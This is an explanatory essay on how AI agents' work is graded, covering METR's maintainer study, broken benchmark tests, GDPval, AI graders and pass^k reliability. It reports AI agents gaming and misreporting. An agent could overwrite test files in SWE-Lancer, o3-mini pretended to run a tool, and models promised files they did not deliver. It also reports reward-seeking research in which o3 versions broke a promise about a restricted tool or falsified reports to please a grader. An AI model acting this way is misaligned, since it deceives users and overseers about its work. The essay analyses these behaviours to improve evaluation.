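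In March 2026 METR published a larger study that fixed both problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects, in which an agent succeeds if its change passes the project's unit tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, including two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the problems. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. They decided whether to accept each change or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason.

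Maintainers may disagree with each other, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when graded by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

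The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written change as a good human one. That is plausible, because their objections to the human changes were mostly small. On average, they rated these changes about 90% of the way to acceptance. But if a maintainer recognised some of the old human changes and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. Other choices favoured the agents. METR deleted stray debugging files from the agents' changes and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four test-passing attempts in the 2025 study had.

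METR also checked whether the gap came from an unreasonably strict demand for finished code. The results were almost the same when it counted a change as successful if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptance.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes. Some changes did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some were poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught many of the bugs and breakages, but unit tests do little to catch long-winded code because they check only what a program does when it runs.

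The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. In the formula, *a* stayed almost the same while *f* rose, so the test score improved much more than the work did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gains were mostly in code quality.

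There is only weak evidence that tests become more misleading as agents improve. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction.

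METR also stresses that its study does not show a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might remove many of the objections to code quality. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra such instructions for one coding benchmark, telling it to follow each project's conventions and avoid unrelated clean-up. The newest model in METR's study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may be different for the agents of late 2026. But anyone who treats passing tests as the final check is relying on the quality of a first attempt made without feedback.

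### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the benchmark that METR had used. OpenAI examined 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% figure is a poor guide to the remaining problems, because faulty tests are likely to be concentrated among the problems that models keep failing.

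OpenAI's audit matters for METR's result because METR counted every change that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. If maintainers would accept many of these changes, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. METR had its maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only one problem. Correcting for that rate made little difference. But 27 problems is a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI's audit also gives reason to suspect a higher rate on the hardest problems.

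OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five to a task, separately classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

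It sorted the faults into four types:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the instructions never mentioned. An expense check would have this fault if it required the corrected amounts to be in column F.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that the agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
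- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other faults mostly cause false fails. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review chose it in 4.1%, so most of the broken tasks were unfair to the models rather than too easy. The leading score of 80.3% is still higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, either because the tests were weak or because it happened to supply a detail that the instructions left out. Adding or subtracting 30% therefore would not correct such a score.

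These faults arise because the tests were written for a different purpose. OpenAI explains that programmers add tests to a change to confirm that this particular change works. They don't design the tests to recognise every other way of solving the same problem.

Repairing a benchmark's tasks can change scores noticeably. In May 2026, a new version of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents compared scored higher on the new version, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%. But false passes remain common in benchmarks of this type. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) reports that, of 180 tasks examined from Terminal-Bench and another coding benchmark, at least 34 have tests that accept work that does not solve the task.

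Zhu and colleagues drew on experience with such faults to write a checklist for people who build benchmarks. The checklist rests on two conditions. Outcome validity requires that a pass really indicates success at the task, a condition that weak unit tests violate. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed if, and only if, it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. The airline tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing violate this second condition.

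Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven had problems with outcome validity and seven with task validity. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. By contrast, OSWorld scored one leading open-source agent 28 points too low on its browser section, because websites had changed since the benchmark's release and broken 13 of the section's 46 tasks.

A single office can also follow the checklist's advice to confirm that a known correct solution passes and to look into surprising results, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks. The finance manager could run the expense check on an accountant's corrected ledger, which should pass, and on the uncorrected original, which should fail. If either result is wrong, the check is not ready to be used on an agent's work.

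Making a check stricter can reduce false passes but increase false fails. When the AI company Mercor (2026) tightened an AI grader to catch answers that hedged between several possibilities, the grader's false fails rose from 5.3% to 8.0%.

### Agents' Last Exam and professional work

Code is unusually easy to test. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to extend program-based grading to professional work in general. Their benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including finance, manufacturing and radiology. Experts supplied projects they had already completed, and each task has a reference result that the agent cannot see.

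A program compares the agent's work with the reference in a way that suits the product. It can check the amounts in a financial workbook within a set tolerance, or measure how far the surface of a 3D part is from where it should be. Usually the work must first meet a condition, called a gate, or its whole score is zero. In one manufacturing task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool, and the score is zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the score is 0.7 times the share of surface points within 0.3 mm of the reference, plus 0.3 times the share within 2 mm. A part with 80% of its points within 0.3 mm and all of them within 2 mm would score 0.86.

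Scoring against a hidden reference can expose work that only looks complete. In a radiology task, the agent had to examine nine chest X-rays and choose, for each, which of two readers had correctly marked a collapsed area of lung. It delivered all three required files, covering all nine cases, so a check of the file format alone would have passed its work. But it had examined only a few of the images in detail and used rules of thumb for the rest, and it scored 0.33 against the reference.

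In the benchmark, programs grade 93.2% of the kinds of task that Sun and colleagues analysed, and an AI model grades the other 6.8%, mostly tasks that produce an image or a video. The model only answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether a game map has the same layout as the original, and a program adds up the answers. Sun and colleagues avoid AI graders elsewhere partly because a new version of the grading model could silently change the ranking of agents. They also argue that asking whether a result "looks right" is too vague to distinguish nearly correct work from correct work, and that anyone with the saved files can rerun a program at no cost.

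Relying on automatic checks narrows the range of tasks a benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues reject a task if the only way to score it is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, unless they can rework the task to produce something checkable. They give "design a role-playing game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task and reproducing an existing game as a suitable one. But a client who commissions a game usually wants a new one. Most of the expense ledger would fit the benchmark, but the memo would be harder to include because its author has to decide what the manager needs to know.

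Agents have improved quickly on the work that does fit. In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, received full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks. On the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with full credit on 45.9% of the 122 public tasks. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow with 43.4% each, then GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%, only four tasks behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

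Some of this rise may come from the new selection of tasks. On the archived leaderboard for the previous version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-6 Astra received full credit on 34.2% of 147 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 38.2%.

The benchmark also has an average score that includes partial credit, and it is easy to confuse with the share of tasks that earn full credit. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 77.4% but earned full credit on 45.9% of tasks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam without naming the measure. That figure matches Astra's average on the older leaderboard, where its share of fully completed tasks was 25 percentage points lower.

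### Repeatability against coverage

An automatic check that always gives the same verdict on the same work repeats its mistakes, whereas a second human reviewer may catch an error that the first overlooked. A hotel test that uses only bills without tax will miss the misread policy in every ledger, for every agent. Running the test on a thousand ledgers gives a precise pass rate, but that rate still counts ledgers with the misread policy as correct.

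METR's study shows that such errors don't always inflate two agents' scores equally, so they can distort comparisons. On the same 95 problems, 61 of GPT-5's changes passed the tests, compared with 60 of Claude 4 Opus's and 63 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse. In its 2025 study, METR also warned that optimising agents for automatic scores may raise the scores without making the agents more useful in practice.

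Repeatability matters most to someone who reruns the same test on each new version of an agent to see whether anything has broken. Coverage matters more to someone about to pay employees from a particular ledger, because an error the check doesn't cover does just as much harm as one it does cover.

For the expense task, the manager can have both to some extent by using programs only to check requirements that are essential and exact. The original files must be unchanged, the claim numbers must be the same as before, and the totals in the memo must match the ledger. If a program finds a violation, the manager can send the ledger back without reading further. Otherwise, the manager still has to judge whether the agent applied the policy correctly and reported the doubtful cases.

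*sudo L7* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, runs automatic checks on 44 of its 60 tasks after the agent finishes and marks any failures that existed before the agent's change. An AI grader receives the results as evidence, but they never determine the score by themselves.

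## Human reviewers and AI models as graders

A program can confirm that the claim numbers are unchanged, but a grader has to judge whether the agent read the travel policy correctly and described the doubtful cases honestly in the memo. The grader can be a person who knows the work or an AI model. Human graders are slower and more expensive than AI models and often disagree with each other, but they are harder to mislead.

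### A verdict or a comparison

A reviewer can judge one deliverable against a standard, as Epoch's staff did when they graded agents' work by hand. A reviewer can also compare two deliverables for the same task, without knowing who made which, and choose the better one.

Choosing the better of two deliverables is often easier than judging each one separately. The reviewer doesn't have to decide exactly where acceptable work begins, and a reviewer who has become stricter over the months will be equally strict with both. Hiding who made each deliverable also stops the reviewer from marking work down because an AI produced it.

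A comparison shows which of two pieces of work is better, but not whether either is acceptable. An agent that wins half of its comparisons may produce acceptable work every time or never. Suppose the finance manager compares the agent's ledger with one that a junior accountant prepared. Both apply the hotel limit to the price with tax and so cut thirty valid claims. The agent wins because the accountant also lost nine receipts, but the manager can use neither ledger. In another month, both ledgers are correct, and the agent loses only because the accountant's memo is clearer. The manager could have used the agent's ledger as it was.

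### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the main blind test comparing agents' work with professionals' work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work and supplied their own deliverables. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

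To grade these 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a year of full-time work.

Graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than the professional's, the highest share of any model. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. These scores date from October 2025, and agents have improved greatly since.

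The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

OpenAI also asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's deliverables were when they had lost to a professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, accounted for about 3% of all ratings. In about 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was usable but weaker than the professional's.

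GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so deliverables that lost and were unusable make up at most about 18% of its work. The total share of unusable work could be higher, because the experts did not rate the deliverables that won, and a deliverable can win because the professional's was also poor, as in the expense example.

GDPval also gives agents more complete instructions than most finance managers would write. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

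In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. They expect AI revenue to be concentrated in a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and built a benchmark covering those fields. The best model scores 12% on it. Their selection of tasks is suited to tracking the strongest models, but GDPval's is more useful to an office deciding whether to delegate ordinary work.

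### Agreement beyond chance

A grader's verdict means little if another competent grader would have given a different one. GDPval codes a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so identical verdicts score 1, opposite ones score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. Two human experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time.

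The automated grader looks almost as good as a second expert, but two graders who each tossed a coin would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If 50% agreement is expected by chance, kappa is 0.42 for two experts and 0.31 for an expert and the automated grader, so the grader achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. These figures are rough because the exact chance level depends on how often each verdict occurs. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa because, they said, it fits their three-valued scores less directly, although a weighted version does give partial credit for ties.

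That dependence can be large, as with the Remote Labor Index, where nearly all the work failed. In GDPval, GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so the agreement expected by chance would be about 78% if ties are ignored. Agreement in GDPval was highest for the weaker models. The paper attributes this to their work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but chance agreement would also raise the figure.

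The table shows two cases in which two reviewers judge 100 ledgers against a standard. In both cases, they disagree about ten ledgers, and each reviewer passes as many ledgers as the other.

| Ledgers | Both pass | Both fail | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 85 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Half good | 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

When most of the ledgers are good, both reviewers reject only five of the 15 that at least one of them rejected. That should worry an office that wants them to catch bad ledgers, even though their overall agreement is 90%. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the reviewers were right, since two people who misread the hotel limit the same way will agree perfectly.

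### How an AI model grades a deliverable

Suppose the finance manager has an AI model grade the agent's ledger. The procedure has five steps.

1. A program collects what the grader needs: the instruction, the claims and receipts, the travel policy, the original ledger, and the agent's ledger and memo.
2. The manager writes the question. It may ask for an overall score from 1 to 5, a choice between two ledgers, or a yes or no on each requirement in a rubric.
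3. The model reads the material and writes its reasons and a verdict in a fixed format.
4. A program extracts the verdicts and combines them, for example by failing the ledger if any must-pass requirement gets a "no". For a choice between two ledgers, it asks again with the order reversed and averages the answers.
5. A person grades a sample of the same ledgers, and the manager compares the two sets of verdicts.

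Technical limits can interfere with automated grading. GDPval's automated grader has no internet access, can run programs only in Python, and sometimes displays documents in the wrong fonts. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons.

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* against skipping the last step, even if the model graded well elsewhere, because a grader that is accurate in one field may not be accurate in another.

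Without a rubric or a reference answer, the grader has to work out what a good ledger would contain. If it misreads the hotel limit as including tax, it will pass an agent that made the same mistake. A rubric can prevent this by including a check that the agent applied the limit to the price before tax. A reference ledger that an accountant has corrected also supplies the right amounts. But unless the manager specifies which differences matter, a grader with a reference ledger may reject a reasonable alternative, as a program that compares ledgers would.

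### How well AI graders match experts

AI graders struggle most where experts rely on judgement and no reference answer exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

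Claude Fable 5 did best, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although those two were among the best models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement with the preferred choice has a kappa of 0.54 for the researchers and 0.20 for Fable 5.

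The 77% somewhat overstates how often researchers agree, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before any discussion or selection, researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher had discussed and held with strong confidence, and to 77% when the two scores also had to differ by at least two points. One expert's first impression of an ordinary pair of proposals is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

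A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each batch of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 could not search the web. The objection has some merit, since Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to think briefly, but more thinking did not consistently help the other models.

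Sensitivity to the order of the proposals explains part of the models' poor results. Reversing the order shifted their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes a constant bias towards one position, but the models with the largest shifts still tended to be less accurate after averaging.

Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a rubric instruction not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. An AI grader might similarly score an expense memo that repeats every phrase of the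 manager's instruction above one that raises a problem the manager hadn't thought of.

AI graders do much better on narrow factual questions. Gritta and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a far weaker model than Fable 5, a set of 133 yes-or-no questions about how agents had carried out 20 research tasks. A typical question was whether the agent had used a search tool to find a certain race. GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators on 95.6% of the questions about public tasks and 98.1% of those about newly written ones, even when the record ran to hundreds of thousands of words. The study was small, and "yes" was often the right answer. But two graders who each answered "yes" at random 83% of the time would agree on only 72% of the questions.

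The form of the question seems to matter more than the strength of the grader. This favours rubrics that split a judgement into facts the grader can look up. Rubrics have gaps, so an office still needs someone to read the whole memo.

### Preference for its own work, and for polish

An AI grader may favour work from the model it is built on. To measure this bias, researchers need human verdicts on the same deliverables, because the model's work may really be better. If people prefer an agent's memos in 50% of comparisons and a grader built on the same model as the agent prefers them in 65%, the 15-point gap suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because the grader might overrate any memo in that style. Comparing its verdicts with those of a grader built on a different model would help distinguish the two explanations.

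In GDPval, the grader built on GPT-5 agreed less with human experts about the work of capable OpenAI models than about the work of other companies' models. Close contests could explain some of this, because experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the strongest model in the test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, yet the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on other companies' models.

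This bias is particularly harmful when an agent uses a copy of itself to check its drafts. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI had GPT-5 pick the best of four GPT-5 submissions, but human experts still gave the final verdicts. If GPT-5 had given those too, a rise in the score might only have shown that the submissions were closer to what GPT-5 tends to rate highly.

A polished appearance can also sway human graders. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and appearance and won more often than GPT-5, which was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI then told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The share of attempts in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

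Some of that gain was deserved, because black squares make a report unfit to send to a client. But an expert who spends an hour grading a deliverable that took seven hours to make can see the layout at once, and has to open the source files to check a total. The finance manager can reduce the effect of polish by checking a sample of amounts and policy decisions before opening the formatted memo.

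### Agents trained to please the grader

A grader used in reinforcement learning can also shape the agent it grades, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sometimes passes bad work, training reinforces the behaviour that led to those passes. The agent may also learn to do what it believes the grader will score highly, against the user's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

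Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because an agent that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) and the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

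grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second

The gap would be 100 points for a model that followed only the grader, −100 for one that followed only the developer, and zero for one that ignored both.

The gap tended to grow from early to late versions, but it stayed small when the documents set other authorities, such as the user and the developer, against each other. Training apparently made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general. The researchers also tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its graders. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

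The effect went beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without the tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

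These were unreleased versions of an older model, with beliefs the researchers had planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often a released model favors what the grader rates highly over what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra optimizes for what an AI grader would rate highly, even where the user wants something else, but that is one commentator's impression.

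An office can create a milder version of the problem without training a model. Suppose the finance manager keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until an AI grader passes the agent's ledgers, and the grader gives higher scores when the accompanying memo says every claim was verified. The manager may end up with instructions that reliably make the agent include that sentence without doing any extra verification. A rising pass rate from this grader is then weak evidence that the ledgers are better. To find out whether they are, the manager can check some by hand, without using the results to tune the instructions.

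### What "finished" is worth as evidence

Nearly every agent ends by reporting on its own work. That report is one more grade, so the formula for how much to trust a pass applies to it too. If 40 of 100 ledgers are good and the agent always reports success on those, the value of its report depends on how often it reports failure on the other 60.

| Failures that the agent admits | Good ledgers among those it reports as successful |
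|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| 90% | 87% |

If the agent never admits failure, its report adds nothing, and the manager knows only what any past record of its ledgers would show.

Agents do sometimes misreport their work. Misreported actions made up about a tenth of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected. Gritta and colleagues watched an agent built on o3-mini pretend to run a program that added up race results. In GDPval, Gemini and Grok often promised files that they didn't deliver. But the manager needs to know what share of failures an agent reports as successes, and that can't be calculated from complaints and individual cases.

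False reports can arise in two ways that call for different checks. An agent that misread the hotel limit may mistakenly report success because it checked its work against the same misreading. Asking it to check again is unlikely to help. If an agent opened 310 receipts but reports that it verified all 400 claims, its trajectory contradicts its report, and a program can catch the discrepancy by counting the receipts that the harness opened.

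The manager can therefore ask for specific statements that someone can compare with the record, instead of a general one like "I verified everything," which offers much less to check. These statements could list the receipts opened, the limit applied to each hotel bill, and the claims left unresolved.

An agent's report that it failed is usually more reliable than its report that it succeeded. Suppose the agent flags 30 of the 60 bad ledgers as failures, along with one of the 40 good ones by mistake. Then 30 of the 31 flagged ledgers are bad, but so are 30 of the 69 it reports as successful. The manager should act on the flags and still check the rest.

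### Grading the trajectory as well

Grading only the deliverable can miss faults in how the agent produced it. Gritta and colleagues argue that tests for fields such as medicine and finance should also grade the process. Their grader reads the whole trajectory, including every tool call, and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The compliance score is the share of "yes" answers, and a weighted version counts riskier omissions more heavily.

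One task asked how many points drivers older than 28 had scored in a certain Formula One race in 2012. It had a 12-question checklist, and three agents produced quite different results:

- The agent built on GPT-4.1 gave the right answer and had a weighted compliance score of 84%. It lost points for adding up the total without the required calculating tool.
- The agent built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97% but gave the wrong answer, because it made a mistake about which drivers qualified.
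- The agent built on o3-mini scored 25% and gave the wrong answer. It skipped the race calendar, chose the wrong race, and pretended to use the calculating tool.

The agents built on GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini each answered eight of the 20 tasks correctly, but their weighted compliance scores on the 15 public tasks were 70% and 44%, respectively. Scoring only the answers would have rated the two agents equal, even though the o3-mini agent routinely skipped required steps.

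An agent can produce a sound result without following the expected steps. GPT-4.1 skipped the tool but still got the sum right, so a user who needed only the total lost nothing. A checklist can also rule out good methods that its author didn't foresee. If it requires the expense agent to open each claim separately, it penalises an agent that matches 350 easy claims with one short, correct program. Gritta and colleagues accept that checklists should allow different methods and call this "a tricky balancing act".

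Whether the agent's method matters depends on what the manager is deciding. If the agent had to keep the original files unchanged and look at every receipt, those requirements are part of the acceptance standard for this ledger, and a correct total doesn't excuse missing them. Most other choices of method don't affect whether the manager can use the ledger today. They matter more when the manager is deciding whether to delegate next year's claims, because an agent that guessed correctly this time may guess wrongly on the next set.

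Agents can also game trajectory grading, as they can other kinds of grading. Gritta and colleagues warn that even the best AI graders can overlook needless tool use, so a grader might not notice if an agent opened all 400 receipts and ignored their contents. A checklist for the expense task would therefore be better if it tested whether the amount in the ledger matches the amount on the receipt the agent opened.

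## Repeated success and average success

Before delegating next year's claims, the finance manager needs to know an agent's reliability as well as its average success rate. Reliability is how dependably an agent performs across repeated attempts and changed conditions, and it can differ between agents with the same average. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a large set of bookkeeping tasks. The steady agent always fails the same fifth, such as every ledger with foreign currency, and always completes the rest. The erratic agent can complete any of the tasks but fails each one about one time in five, with no pattern that anyone can find.

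Most delegators should prefer the steady agent if they can find out what it fails at. A manager whose company never uses foreign currency could give it twelve monthly ledgers and get twelve good ones back. The erratic agent's chance of getting all twelve right is 0.8¹², or about 7%. A consistent failure is also easier to trace. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website of test results, researchers report that an agent failed every task with an Excel file because its harness lacked a software import. They found the fault and fixed it, which would have been harder if the failures had been random.

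The preference reverses if the manager can't predict the steady agent's failures but can detect a failure afterwards. The erratic agent can then try again, and it succeeds within two attempts 96% of the time and within three attempts 99% of the time, while the steady agent would fail again. The manager can also detect failures by comparing two runs. If the erratic agent makes different mistakes each time, its two ledgers will disagree in 36% of cases, and the manager will know to look for an error. Two wrong ledgers from the steady agent would probably match, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

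Steadiness alone also helps little when a manager's twelve jobs are all of different kinds. If the jobs are a random draw from the whole set, either agent has about a 7% chance of succeeding at all twelve.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the average share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task and its attempts are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

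| Attempts (k) | Steady agent, pass@k | Steady agent, pass^k | Erratic agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If the agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

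C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 32%. That shortcut is too generous on average, because taking a power inflates the result of a lucky run by more than it lowers the result of an unlucky one. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k).

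Pass@k is the right measure for someone who can recognise a success, such as a programmer with good tests who can discard failed attempts. Pass^k suits someone who will use whatever the agent returns. The two scores can differ widely. On APEX-Accounting, the best pass@8 was about eight times the best pass^8.

### How GPT-4o's failures were distributed

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with the customer service benchmark τ-bench. An AI model plays a customer with a request, such as returning part of an order. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and make the right changes in a database. On the online shop tasks, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%.

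If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. If it had always completed the same 61% of tasks and always failed the others, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The actual figure lies between the two, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks, but GPT-4o must also have completed many tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

The two scores alone don't show which tasks a company could have handed over. They fit an agent that always completes a quarter of the tasks and completes each of the others 48% of the time. They also fit an agent that never completes 31% of the tasks and completes each of the others 88% of the time, so it isn't certain to complete any task. Pass^2 would distinguish the two agents, at 42% for the first and 53% for the second, and a table of results for each task would be even better.

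Some of the variation in τ-bench comes from the simulated customer, a model that words its requests differently each time. This is reasonable to include, because a company also gets the same request in many wordings. But it means a low pass^8 is not due to randomness in the agent alone.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repeated success as one part of reliability. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure and nobody can list all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will encounter. They instead identified four concerns that recur in the safety standards of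 aviation, nuclear power, cars and railways, and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether attempts at the same task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether attempts use each kind of action about equally often |
| | Action order | Whether attempts take their actions in the same order |
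| | Resources | Whether attempts use similar amounts of time, money and computing |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools break down |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats and tool names change |
| | Instructions | How much remains when someone rewords the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the share of tasks done correctly |
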